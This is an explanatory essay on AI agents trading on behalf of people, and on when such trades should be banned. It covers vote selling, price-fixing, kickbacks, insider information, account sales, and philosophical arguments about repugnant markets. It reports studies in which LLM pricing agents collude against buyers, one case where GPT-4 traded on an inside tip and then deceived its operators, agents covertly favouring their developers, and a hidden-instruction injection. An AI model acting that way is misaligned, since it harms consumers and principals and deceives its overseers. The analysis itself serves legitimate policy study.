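# Which trades between AI agents should be prohibited even when both sides gain

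## What it means to forbid a trade that both sides want

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as bargaining or paying, on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Economists expect these agents to make trading much cheaper. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) list searching, communicating and contracting among the costs that should fall. When bargaining costs almost nothing, agents will reach deals that nobody would have bothered to propose before, including some that human societies forbid, or would forbid if they had thought of them.

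Suppose two personal agents arrange the sale of a vote. Dana is about to move out of town and has a mail ballot she does not plan to use. She has told her agent to raise money from things she no longer needs. Ruth owns a lot, and a measure on the same ballot would rezone it for a nightclub. She has told her agent to buy votes for the measure for up to $100 each. The agents agree on $60, and Dana fills in the ballot as Ruth wishes. Both women are pleased, and neither lied to or threatened the other.

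Many people would still forbid this trade. Leuker, Samartzidis and Hertwig (2021), in *What makes a market transaction morally repugnant?*, had 1,554 people judge 51 market transactions. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the study, the three that drew the strongest disapproval were selling voting rights, selling brides, and selling rights to hunt endangered animals. This seems odd because, if no one has to trade, opening a market could only make people better off, a puzzle described by Hauge, Kverndokk and Lange (2024) in *On the Opposition to Market Institutions on Moral Grounds*.

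### Repugnant transactions

Such trades are usually called repugnant transactions, a name given by Alvin Roth, an economist who shared the 2012 Nobel prize for work on market design. In slides on kidney donation, Roth (2016) defines a repugnant transaction as one that some people want to make and that others think should not be allowed. He uses a narrower wording in an interview, The Conversation's *How economics can help save lives*, where he describes the objectors as people whom the transaction does not directly affect. On the radio, in Hidden Brain's *For Sale, By Owner*, he says only that it may be hard to see what harm they suffer. Dana's sale of her vote might not count as repugnant on the narrower wording, because it affects her neighbours, who have to live with the result of the vote. But Roth's own list of examples includes vote selling, which suggests that he works with the broader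 wording.

Roth's stock example is horse meat. In 1998 Californians voted 60 to 40 percent to ban its sale for human consumption. The law exists because some Californians would eat horse meat and a majority of voters thought they shouldn't. Roth (2007) explains in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* that the law has nothing to do with food safety, and it apparently still lets people sell horse meat as pet food.

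The long table in that paper includes live donor organs and indentured servitude, but also interest on loans, life insurance, ticket scalping, tradable pollution permits, the sale of church offices, and dwarf-tossing, in which customers pay to throw a small person. Several of these are now ordinary business in most places. A trade can also be legal and still be repugnant. British respondents in Leuker's survey, for example, disapproved strongly of carbon emissions trading, which is lawful in Britain. People do not reliably judge similar trades alike. Roth compares dwarf-tossing with wife-carrying, a sport with a world championship. He also compares the kickbacks that vendors pay to purchasing agents, which are a crime, with the frequent flyer miles that business travellers collect on flights they book for their companies.

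The same person can even object to a kind of trade and take part in it. Dana might sell her ballot and still support a law against selling ballots. *Repugnant Transactions*, by Erkut and Kübler, begins with a former German health minister who had publicly opposed commercial surrogacy and then became a parent through surrogacy abroad.

Repugnance in this sense differs from disgust, because a disgusting trade finds no buyers and so needs no ban. Roth told Hidden Brain that California has no law against drinking spit, probably because no one wants to do it. In a 2026 interview with Thought Economics, he adds that people who object to a repugnant transaction often can't detect it unless someone tells them.

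Theft, fraud and coercion are also a separate matter, because one party is not willing. A theft victim never agreed to a trade, a fraud victim agreed to a different trade from the one that took place, and a coerced party agreed only to escape a threat. *The Morality of Market Exchanges* makes much the same distinction, between plainly unethical market conduct and voluntary exchanges that create gains but still meet moral objections. Agents create new ways to engage in such unethical conduct. If Ruth hides instructions in a message so that Dana's agent gives the ballot away for a dollar, she has cheated Dana, and objecting to that doesn't require a theory of repugnance.

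Murder for hire is harder to classify than Roth allows, because the client and the killer are both willing. He tells Thought Economics that it lacks the structure of a repugnant transaction, since it is an assault on an unwilling victim. The contract between client and killer differs from a drug deal, for example, in how large the harm to an outsider is and how directly it falls on one person. Harm that a trade does to someone who did not agree to it is a third-party harm, which economists call a negative externality. Practically everyone accepts forbidding a trade between willing parties when the third-party harm is a death. People start to disagree when the harm is small and thinly spread, or when it is hard to find any.

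### Whose benefit?

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The textbook case for free exchange is that a voluntary trade is a Pareto improvement, because otherwise both sides would not agree to it. Agreement between two people is decent evidence that both benefit, but "mutually beneficial" is ambiguous when AI agents make the trade. It could mean that the trade benefits the agents, as measured by the goals their principals assigned them, or that it benefits the principals, or everyone the trade affects.

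These are easier to tell apart with some invented numbers. Suppose the rezoning would be worth $100,000 to Ruth, and one more vote raises the measure's chance of passing by one in a thousand. A vote is then worth $100 to her, which is where her limit came from. Suppose also that 400 households near the lot would each lose $500 to noise if the nightclub opened, for a total of $200,000. One extra vote then costs them an expected $200, or 50 cents per household.

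Both agents did well by their assigned goals. Dana's agent had to raise money and raised $60. Ruth's agent had to find votes at up to $100 and got one for $60. But we learn very little about a trade from knowing that it was mutually beneficial in this sense, because nearly every deal that agents close will be. An agent that works as intended does not accept an offer that scores worse than no deal.

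Whether Dana herself gained depends on what the ballot was worth to her. If she would have given it up for $10, she is $50 better off. But perhaps the ballot also carries a school board race, her sister teaches at the school, and Dana would have wanted $150. Then she has lost $90, though her agent correctly counts the deal as a success because she never mentioned the school board. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare this problem to incomplete contracts. Nobody can write down in advance what they would want in every case, which leaves a gap between what the agent chooses and what its human would prefer.

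People may also widen that gap on purpose. Hadfield and Koh recall Thomas Schelling's point that it can help to bargain through a delegate with different incentives, typically one who is less desperate for a deal, and they note that an AI agent's preferences are much easier to adjust than a human agent's. Dana might tell her agent to hold out for $90 when she would take $10. If Ruth, for the same reason, tells hers to refuse anything above $50, the agents' goals block the trade, although any price between $10 and $100 would have suited both women.

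Once we include the 400 households, the sale is not a Pareto improvement, because it leaves each of them 50 cents worse off. This is true whatever Dana thinks of her ballot. With these numbers, the sale also loses money overall.

| Whose gain counts | If Dana would have sold for $10 | If Dana would have wanted $150 |
|---|---|---|
| The agents, by their assigned goals | Both succeed | Both succeed |
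| The principals | Dana +$50, Ruth +$40 | Dana −$90, Ruth +$40 |
| Everyone affected | −$110 in total, after the households' $200 loss | −$250 in total, after the households' $200 loss |

A trade's place in the bottom row is not enough reason to ban it, because a law against every trade that leaves somebody worse off would forbid most shopping. If Ruth buys the last cheap bicycle in town, for example, the next buyer has to pay more.

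It is also unclear who belongs in that row. If the measure was certain to pass anyway, Dana's vote does the households no harm, but many people would still want the sale forbidden, and their objection may itself count as a harm. In a case recounted in Roth's 2007 paper, a UN body in effect decided that it did. After French municipalities banned dwarf-tossing, a man who earned his living by it complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, arguing that "dignity consists in having a job". The committee sided with France on grounds of public order and human dignity. Roth reads the decision as treating repugnance as a negative externality: the activity was so repugnant that it diminished human dignity, a public good. If that reasoning applied generally, enough disapproving strangers could make any transaction harmful, including same-sex marriage, which is one of Roth's examples of a repugnant transaction.

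### How far agents trade already

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the closest thing so far to a market where Dana's and Ruth's agents might meet. In December 2025 the company had its model Claude interview 69 employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each interview took less than ten minutes, and everyone got a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in plain language on Slack, the workplace chat service, without consulting the employees.

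Anthropic ran four of these markets in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that people later brought in their belongings and swapped them. Participants did not learn which market was real until they had completed the survey. The real market produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants scored each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, where the two ends meant that one side or the other had got a bad deal. Scores were around 4, the balanced midpoint, and 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

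The choice of model changed the prices. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in markets where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Opus users also closed about two more deals each. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

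People with the weaker model did not notice. Fairness ratings averaged 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them.

Differences of a few dollars among volunteers from a single AI company are weak evidence for a forecast. Each deal may also have left Haiku's users better off than no deal, since both sides can gain from an uneven split. But if people can't tell a good result from a worse one, their satisfaction isn't much evidence that they gained. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a harsher result from experiments on agents bargaining over consumer goods, in which users with less capable agents face significant financial losses against stronger ones.

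It is hard to tell who gained from some of the Project Deal trades. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which met the agent's goal, but it is doubtful that he benefited. Another participant, Mikaela, told her agent to buy a gift for itself for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Anthropic keeps the balls in its office on Claude's behalf, and it is not obvious who gained from the purchase.

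Consumer AI agents available in late 2026 can handle parts of a trade for their users. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States in September, and the company says it can fill out forms and negotiate for its user (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Muse pays through Stripe's Link service and has a free tier (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). OpenAI's rival agent, Dots, reached ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an agent that notices a price cut on a television its user has just bought and starts a refund request once the user approves. Demand may lag behind supply, since most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money (Sataua, 2026, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*).

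Firms' AI agents already negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). In June, Mastercard launched a service that lets agents complete transactions with each other, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026).

The companies that supply agents have a stake in these deals too. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Meta would then earn money when a deal closes, whether or not the deal was good for the user. For the reasons Roth gives, it is hard to predict whether people will see that cut as a kickback or as something more like frequent flyer miles.

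Muse has two safeguards that might stop Dana's agent from selling her ballot. Each user gets an isolated virtual machine, so agents cannot reach each other, according to Constantin. This protects one user's data from another user's agent, but Muse can send email, so two agents could still bargain that way. The stronger safeguard is approval. In Britain, where Muse launched in November, the user must approve each purchase separately, even at a shop they have already connected, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). If the same rule covered sales, Dana would have to agree before her agent sold her ballot, and she might remember the school board, but the 400 households would still have no say.

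## Deals in which two agents gain and someone else pays

Harm to outsiders is the least disputed reason to forbid a trade. People who would legalise the sale of horse meat usually still want a law against price-fixing, because a cartel raises prices for buyers who had no part in the agreement.

### Price-fixing

Suppose two firms sell the same paint. A tin costs $20 to make, and buyers want 100 − P tins a day at a price of P dollars. If the firms compete, each undercuts the other until the price falls to $20. Buyers then take 80 tins a day, and the firms make no profit.

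Now the firms' AI agents agree to charge $60, the price that maximizes the firms' combined profit, (P − 20) × (100 − P). Buyers take 40 tins, and the firms share a profit of 40 × $40 = $1,600. The buyers lose $2,400. Of this, $1,600 is the extra $40 they pay for each tin they still buy. The other $800, which nobody receives, comes from the 40 tins they no longer buy, which were worth on average $20 more to them than the competitive price.

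Agents sometimes strike such deals openly. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a forum post, describes a simulated auction in which the sellers were agents run by large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The agents were told to maximise profit and given an optional chat channel. Models from every major developer repeatedly used the channel to form cartels, and one agent proposed to another that all sellers ask for 63. Nobody had told them to collude, but the prompt described each agent as purely an execution algorithm, which may have discouraged them from questioning what they were doing.

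Agents that reach high prices without communicating pose a harder problem. In the classic experiment, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had programs repeatedly set prices against each other using Q-learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the others responded with low prices for a while and then gradually raised them again, which made undercutting unprofitable. *Artificial Collusion* objects that Q-learning takes too long to learn this behavior to matter to a real firm, and that the result depends on competitors committing to the same algorithm.

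The first objection does not apply to language models, because they need no training in the particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, with 21 runs for each of two prompts. Each agent saw all past prices and its own sales and profits. Both prompts included an instruction to maximise long-run profit, and one also included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts. They were higher without the reminder, and profits in that case came close to those of a monopolist.

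The same team then rewound the runs and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent set a higher price, which is fairly good evidence that concern about price wars causes some of the effect. An August 2026 revision reports that the main results hold with the newer GPT-5.2.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) later tested how easily this kind of collusion breaks down, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. Two similar, patient agents priced 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one agent cared only about short-run profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's past prices. It rose from 22% with two sellers to 36% with three, then fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference.

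A mixture of vendors doesn't reliably protect buyers either. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four vendors with reasoning turned down as far as it would go. Each mix got 20 runs of 200 rounds. Lee measured how much of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel the sellers captured:

| Models setting the four prices | Share of the cartel's extra profit |
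|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four GPT | None |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| One of each | 2% |

In most of the GPT runs, prices drifted above even the monopoly level, so buyers paid more than a cartel would have charged, and the sellers lost too many customers to profit from the higher prices. Lee also found that in mixed markets Gemini, which opened at the highest price, earned less than Claude or DeepSeek. A court that punished whichever firm raised prices first would therefore miss the firms that profited most.

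These are all toy markets, but there is some evidence from real ones. Lee cites a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, which found that margins in local duopolies rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

### What antitrust law can reach

US law against price-fixing targets agreements between competitors. The main case involving AI so far concerns RealPage, whose software collected data from competing landlords and recommended rents to them. In a November 2025 settlement, RealPage agreed to use only rental data at least twelve months old, to report rents no more narrowly than by state, and to accept a monitor. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, explained how the law applies to AI in his 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*. He said such cases depend on whether the competitors had an agreement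 among themselves. Two courts dismissed suits over hotel pricing software, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged such an agreement.

Glad argues that intent lies in the human decision to contribute to the system and rely on it, so a firm that sends its agent to arrange a cartel with another firm's agent cannot defend itself by blaming the model. But in the experiments without a chat channel, no one decided to collude, and there was no deal to forbid. Itay Goldstein, who co-wrote a study in which trading bots formed cartels in simulated financial markets, told Fortune that looking for communication is the wrong way to think about algorithms (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*). The American Antitrust Institute (2025) reports no consensus yet on whether existing law covers this kind of collusion.

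California has tried to update its law with *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025), which defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more people, that draws on competitor data to influence a price. The law forbids using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and forbids coercing anyone into adopting the price it recommends. Two paint firms whose agents run on the same language model and read each other's posted prices might well be using such an algorithm, since the definition isn't limited to secret data, but they would break the law only if they conspired or coerced someone.

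An early draft of California's AB 325 would have banned algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, but legislators dropped this, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025). The law also doesn't cover a pricing tool that a firm owns and uses itself (Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*). Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* concludes that AB 325 may not outlaw anything that was legal before. However, to start a lawsuit, a plaintiff now needs only facts that make a conspiracy plausible, and no longer needs facts that tend to rule out independent action. That should help plaintiffs when agents collude openly and leave few traces, but it doesn't make parallel pricing a conspiracy.

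Another approach is to make high prices unprofitable, whether or not anyone agreed to them. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tried this with pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, using whichever of the two prompts had led to more collusion in the GPT-4 experiment. With no intervention, prices settled 57% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. A warning that someone was monitoring the market cut this to 24%. A hidden penalty that grew with the accumulated overcharge cut it to 8%. Adding a third seller, which priced at random around the competitive level for two sellers, pushed prices below the competitive level for three.

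Garra tested only one model, with only seven runs per condition. Evidence on plain instructions is also mixed. A study that Lee summarises found that telling agents not to collude had no reliable effect, while Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to such instructions. But if the penalty result holds up, a regulator could act on prices without proving that two agents made a deal.

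### Kickbacks

Unlike a cartel, which harms outsiders, a kickback harms one agent's own principal. Suppose a clinic's purchasing agent can buy gloves at $100 a case, or identical gloves from a second supplier at $110. The second supplier offers $6 a case in return for the order. If both suppliers have the same costs, the second earns $4 a case more than it would by selling at the market price, someone on the buying side gets $6, and the clinic pays $10 too much.

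A corrupt human purchaser would keep the $6, but an AI agent has no obvious use for it, so the money would more likely go to the company that built or runs the agent. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call such companies shadow principals. The user thinks the agent works only for them, while it subtly favours its developer, an advertiser or someone else. Selling a place in an assistant's recommendations is a similar practice.

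Frequent flyer miles resemble kickbacks. An employee who picks a $500 flight over a $400 one to collect the miles costs the employer $100. Yet Roth observes that no law and few company rules restrict the miles, and that people regard them as an appropriate reward. This may be because employers know about the miles and can cap fares or treat the miles as part of the employee's pay. If that is right, the harm in a kickback comes from hiding the payment, and a ban need only cover payments that the principal has not agreed to.

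But disclosure helps the user of an AI agent less than it helps an employer with a travel policy. A user may know that Meta plans to take a cut of purchases made through its agent and still be unable to tell whether a particular purchase was bad. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and defends a larger role for bargaining between agents, expects users to identify disloyal agents quickly and abandon them. This seems optimistic given Anthropic's Project Deal, where people with the weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals as fair as people with the stronger model did.

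### Inside information

An agent can also sell what its principal knows. Suppose an AI agent at a law firm handles the papers for a takeover. The target's shares trade at $40, and the bidder will offer $50. A trading agent would pay a few dollars a share to learn of the offer before it is announced.

Manabat's *Artificial Insider* traces how US law came to forbid this. Since 1961, corporate insiders have had to disclose what they know or abstain from trading. In 1997 the Supreme Court extended liability to outsiders who trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. Under this second theory, the victims are the sources of the information, here the law firm and its client. The sale wrongs them much as a kickback would.

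Some people would allow insider trading, mainly because they think it makes prices more accurate. If insiders start buying at $40, the price might rise to $46 before the announcement, and a pensioner who was going to sell that week anyway would get $6 more per share. But shareholders who sell only because the price has risen lose, since they miss the rest of the increase.

Someone has to take the other side of an insider's trades. Suppose one order in ten comes from a trader who knows that the share price is about to move by $10. A dealer who fills 100 orders of one share each loses $100 to the ten informed traders and must recover it by charging everyone $1 per trade. The loss then falls on all traders, in amounts too small for most of them to notice. Insiders who can trade on news also have a reason to delay publishing it.

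Most of this dispute is irrelevant when an agent sells a secret without permission, because the client whose secret it was has a complaint either way. It matters when the source consents, for example if a company let its executives' agents sell news as part of their pay. Then one has to compare the value of having prices reflect news sooner with the $1 on every trade.

Agents may also trade on secrets that no one arranged to sell them. Manabat describes a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 acted as a trading agent under pressure. It traded on an inside tip and then deceived its operators about it.

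### Selling a reputation

Customers choose agents partly by their record, so a good record is worth money. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model the record as capital that an agent can cash in at any time by cheating its current customers, dropping its identity and starting again under another. This is tempting when new identities are easy to get and a record is quick to rebuild. Their example is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, where replacing an identity may be much easier than replacing a legally registered business.

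Selling the account is another way to profit from a good reputation. Suppose a retiring bookkeeper has an agent with 2,000 good reviews, and the account will soon be worthless to her. A fraudster who expects to take $5,000 from customers before the rating collapses offers her $2,000 for it. Both of them gain, but the customers lose $5,000 because they relied on a record that someone else had earned.

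But a competent bookkeeper might want to buy the account too, just as people often sell businesses together with their names. A complete ban would also stop that sale. It would miss a problem peculiar to AI agents as well, because the owner can swap the underlying model for a cheaper one without selling anything, and the old reviews become just as misleading. Requiring the record to show any change of owner or model would fit the harm better. Gatta and colleagues consider a deposit that the agent forfeits if it misbehaves, but note that it may also make honest work more expensive.

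### When each contract is harmless and the whole class is not

A single deal involving a cartel, a kickback or a stolen account can do noticeable harm. The economist Kaushik Basu pointed out that a class of contracts can hurt outsiders even if no single contract does. His best-known example is workplace harassment. A worker who agrees to put up with harassment in return for higher pay seems to hurt nobody else. But if employers can offer such contracts freely, jobs without harassment may end up paying less, which hurts workers who refuse to accept it.

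When some buyers waive a right for a discount, other buyers can end up paying more. Suppose 1,000 people a year buy a vacuum cleaner that costs $80 to supply. Each buyer has the right to take a complaint to an independent arbitrator, whose office costs $10,000 a year however many people use it. To cover both costs, the seller charges everyone $90. If the seller then offers the machine for $80 to anyone who gives up the right, the buyers who keep it have to cover the whole cost of the office.

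| Buyers who have waived the right | Price for those who keep it |
|---|---|
| 0 | $90 |
| 1 | $90.01 |
| 500 | $100 |
| 800 | $130 |
| 900 | $180 |

The first waiver costs every other buyer a cent. Suppose 900 buyers value the right at $5 and the other 100 value it at $60. The 900 all waive it, since each saves $10 by giving up something worth $5. The other 100 now face a price of $180. Keeping the right would cost each of them $100, which is more than the $60 it is worth to them, so they waive it too. Each of them has then saved $10 and lost something worth $60. In total, the 900 have gained $4,500 and the 100 have lost $5,000, and the right has disappeared even though it was worth $10,500 a year to the buyers and cost only $10,000.

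AI agents would speed this up. A person in a hurry may ignore an offer to waive arbitration, but 1,000 agents told to find the lowest price could all accept it by the afternoon. Some of the 100 would probably lose the right before they knew about the offer, because they had never thought to mention arbitration to an agent.

An obvious objection is that the 100 lose only through a change in price, like a shopper who arrives after the last cheap bicycle has sold. The 900 had also been subsidising them. If the 900 valued the right at $4 each instead of $5, it would be worth $9,600 in total, less than it costs, and the waivers would produce a net gain even though the 100 lost just as much as before. The class argument therefore needs a further premise to justify a ban. One possible premise is that the right is worth its cost. Basu relied on another in the harassment case, that nobody should have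 to pay extra for wanting this particular protection.

### Pricing the harm instead

Krier's essay proposes an alternative to all of these bans. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle the matter between themselves if bargaining were cheap and easy. Governments imposed general rules because bargaining with everyone affected has usually been too expensive. Krier thinks that once AI agents do the bargaining, people could put a price on many harms that governments now ban.

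The case for letting agents negotiate over a harm is strongest where the harm varies a lot from one occasion to another. Krier imagines a family whose child has asthma. Their agent announces a high price for driving a diesel truck down their street, and the truck's agent either pays or takes another route. A neighbour in labour gets through free, because everyone's agents know that their principals would want that. A ban on diesel would treat the two journeys alike. Each household's agent might also know how much the household minds the fumes, which no official knows.

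A zoning law that prohibited all nightclubs could prevent a Pareto improvement. In the vote-selling example, the nightclub would cost 400 households $500 each, more in total than it was worth to Ruth. If it had been worth $300,000 to her, her agent could have skipped the ballot and offered every household $600. Each household would have gained $100, and Ruth would have kept $60,000.

Most of the other trades above would end if the agents had to bargain with the losers. A clinic that heard about the kickback would buy the cheaper gloves. A shareholder who knew about the takeover wouldn't sell at $40, and customers who knew that a fraudster had bought the account would leave. The paint buyers would want $2,400 to put up with a cartel that earns the sellers $1,600. Banning these deals gives up very little, because the agents and the losers could hardly ever agree on a price.

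That assumes the buyers start with a right to competitive prices. If the sellers had a right to collude, the buyers could pay them $2,000 a day not to. The price of paint would still be $20, but the sellers would be $2,000 a day richer, and anyone who could credibly threaten to form a cartel would have a reason to make the threat. Krier accepts this point in general and calls the starting allocation of rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality".

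Krier also concedes that courts must still enforce the deals, for instance when a trucking company refuses to pay what its agent promised. Some questions about a community's values should, in his view, go to a vote in which wealth doesn't count. He also thinks the state must forbid some things, because no one can bargain with a person who intends to release a pathogen. Krier wants agents to trade within limits set by law, so his disagreement with defenders of bans is about how much the law should forbid.

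### Holdouts, unequal wealth and people with no agent

If Ruth needs all 400 households to agree, any one of them can demand a very high price. Krier suggests a bargaining club, in which each household privately enters the least it would accept and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, with the same price for everyone. Krier says a household would then gain nothing by exaggerating and might prevent the deal.

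This isn't right if the common price has to satisfy everyone. Say Ruth would pay up to $750 per household, and one family that would accept $500 enters $700. The price rises to $700 for all 400 households, Ruth still agrees, and the family has gained by exaggerating. If another family enters $800, the deal fails and everybody loses. The club could ignore the highest entries, but then it would force the deal on some families at a price they had refused. Faster agents don't solve this problem, because only the family knows its true minimum. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that even two bargainers with this kind of private knowledge cannot, in general, be sure of closing every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy.

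Krier's second answer is to tax the price each person claims. At 2% a year, a household that demands $5,000 pays $100. The tax discourages bluffing, but it also charges the family with the asthmatic child $1,000 a year for truthfully saying they would need $50,000.

The vacuum cleaner buyers have the opposite problem, which is that people hold back their money. The 100 who care about arbitration stand to lose $5,000 in total, and the other 900 stand to gain $4,500 from waiving it. If each of the 100 paid $47.50 to have the 900 carry on as before, everyone would be better off than under the waivers. But each of the 100 would do better still by letting the others pay. If eleven of them hold back, the remaining 89 stand to lose only $4,450, which is less than the $4,500 they would have to pay the 900.

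Unequal wealth is harder to design around. Krier hopes that 10,000 residents of a poor district could instantly form a coalition and name a joint price for a factory's pollution. That would be better than getting nothing, but the price would still be low because people who need cash will accept less, as Krier says of a poor farmer selling to a rich factory. The factory would go wherever people were poorest. In 1991 Lawrence Summers signed a World Bank memo suggesting that locating polluting industries in low-income countries would be efficient. Roth recalls that it caused an outcry, although a US law allowing firms to trade pollution permits had passed a year earlier with little controversy.

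Richer people may also have better agents. Krier expects the technology to become a cheap commodity, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Stocker and Lehr worry about an arms race that favours whoever has more computing power, data and skill. Agents bargain with each other and phones don't, so having a slightly worse agent could hurt its owner more than having a slightly worse phone.

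For people with no agent, Krier proposes vouchers or a publicly funded basic agent, modeled on public defenders. This could work for adults who can't afford an agent, but it doesn't help people who will move to the street next year or who aren't born yet, because they have nobody to instruct an agent for them. Buyers priced out by a cartel are also easy to overlook. If someone would have bought paint at $30 but leaves without it because it is $60, there is no receipt, and nobody knows to compensate them unless an agent logged the search.

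## Objections that remain when nobody outside the deal is harmed

Dana's agent still has its instruction to raise money from things she no longer needs. Suppose it spots her grandfather's medal for bravery in a photograph of a drawer and sells the medal for $800 to the agent of Victor, a collector. The sale harms nobody outside the deal, but many people would still dislike it. If the medal were the Medal of Honor, the highest US military decoration, the sale would also be a federal crime.

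Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell whether an objection like this is more than distaste, and they lead to different conclusions about the medal.

### Goods that money shouldn't reach

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer observes that societies distribute different goods on different grounds. Medical care should go to the sick, prizes to the deserving, and political office to those who persuade the voters. Walzer has little objection to a rich person owning a yacht, but he objects if the same money also buys an office, an honour and a light sentence, because then whoever comes first in one sphere of life comes first in all of them.

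Walzer lists fourteen "blocked exchanges", including the sale of people, votes, verdicts, prizes and exemptions from jury duty. Krawiec (2009) explains some legal bans by saying that the state won't let people part with certain things, even harmless ones, because they bear so closely on a person's rights and responsibilities as a member of the community.

Applying Walzer's idea to a trade means asking what the community thinks the good is for, and then whether the trade lets money decide who gets it. Buying the medal gets Victor some metal and a ribbon, but nobody will honour him for bravery, so the sale seems fine. It would not seem fine if he wore the medal to a veterans' parade, or if he had paid the officials who award it.

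This method needs a community that agrees on what its goods mean. People in the same town disagree about surrogacy, and agents can match a seller in one country with a buyer in another who may not share the seller's understanding of the good. Walzer's list also includes "desperate exchanges", such as work at terrible wages that people accept only because they have no alternative, and his objection to these doesn't depend on what the goods mean. In *From Babyselling to Boilerplate*, the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin treats desperation as one of two main accounts of why some sales are wrong. On that account, whether Dana was about to lose her home matters far more than the fact that her agent sold a medal.

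### The corruption objection

Some people would say that the medal shouldn't have a price at all, because buying and selling a good damages its value or meaning. This is the corruption objection. In *What Money Can't Buy*, the philosopher Michael Sandel (1998) separates it from the worry that poverty forces people into trades. If the sale would still seem wrong were Dana and Victor equally rich and equally well informed, unfairness isn't the problem. Fairness can even favour a sale. A Cato Institute review of Sandel's later book argues that a market in the right to raise children would move money from rich adopters to poor parents.

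There are a few things money can't buy, such as friendship, since a hired friend isn't really a friend. But Sandel (2013) points out that money can buy kidneys, so anyone who objects to a kidney market needs another reason.

One objection comes from Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), which argues that there are different ways to value things. We use a tool, respect a colleague and love a child, and it would be a mistake to treat the child like the tool. Market norms suit things we merely use. Buyers and sellers deal impersonally, look after their own interests, and walk away when they are unhappy instead of arguing for a change. Anderson asks how a good deserves to be valued and whether those norms fit. A grandfather's medal probably deserves something like reverence, so selling it to the highest bidder is a poor way to value it. Selling it to his regiment's museum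 would be better, even at the same price.

But people often treat heirlooms badly, and few would want a law against it. Anderson's case for legal limits also depends on the premises that people can value things in all these ways only if some parts of life stay free of market norms, and that the state may protect those parts.

Radin's version depends more on the owner. *Market-Inalienability* (1987) distinguishes fungible property, which money can replace, from personal property, which has become part of who someone is. A ring is fungible to the jeweller who sells it but can become personal to someone who marries with it. Radin argues that some goods are so personal that the law should let people give them away but not sell them. The medal may be personal to Dana if it reminds her of her grandfather, but that is less likely if she never met him.

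In *Invaluable Goods*, a review of Radin's later book, the economist Kenneth Arrow doubts that the law can judge what is too personal to sell any better than people can by making their own choices in a market. He seems right about the medal, since no official knows what it means to Dana. However, his alternative requires Dana to make the choice, and she didn't make this one.

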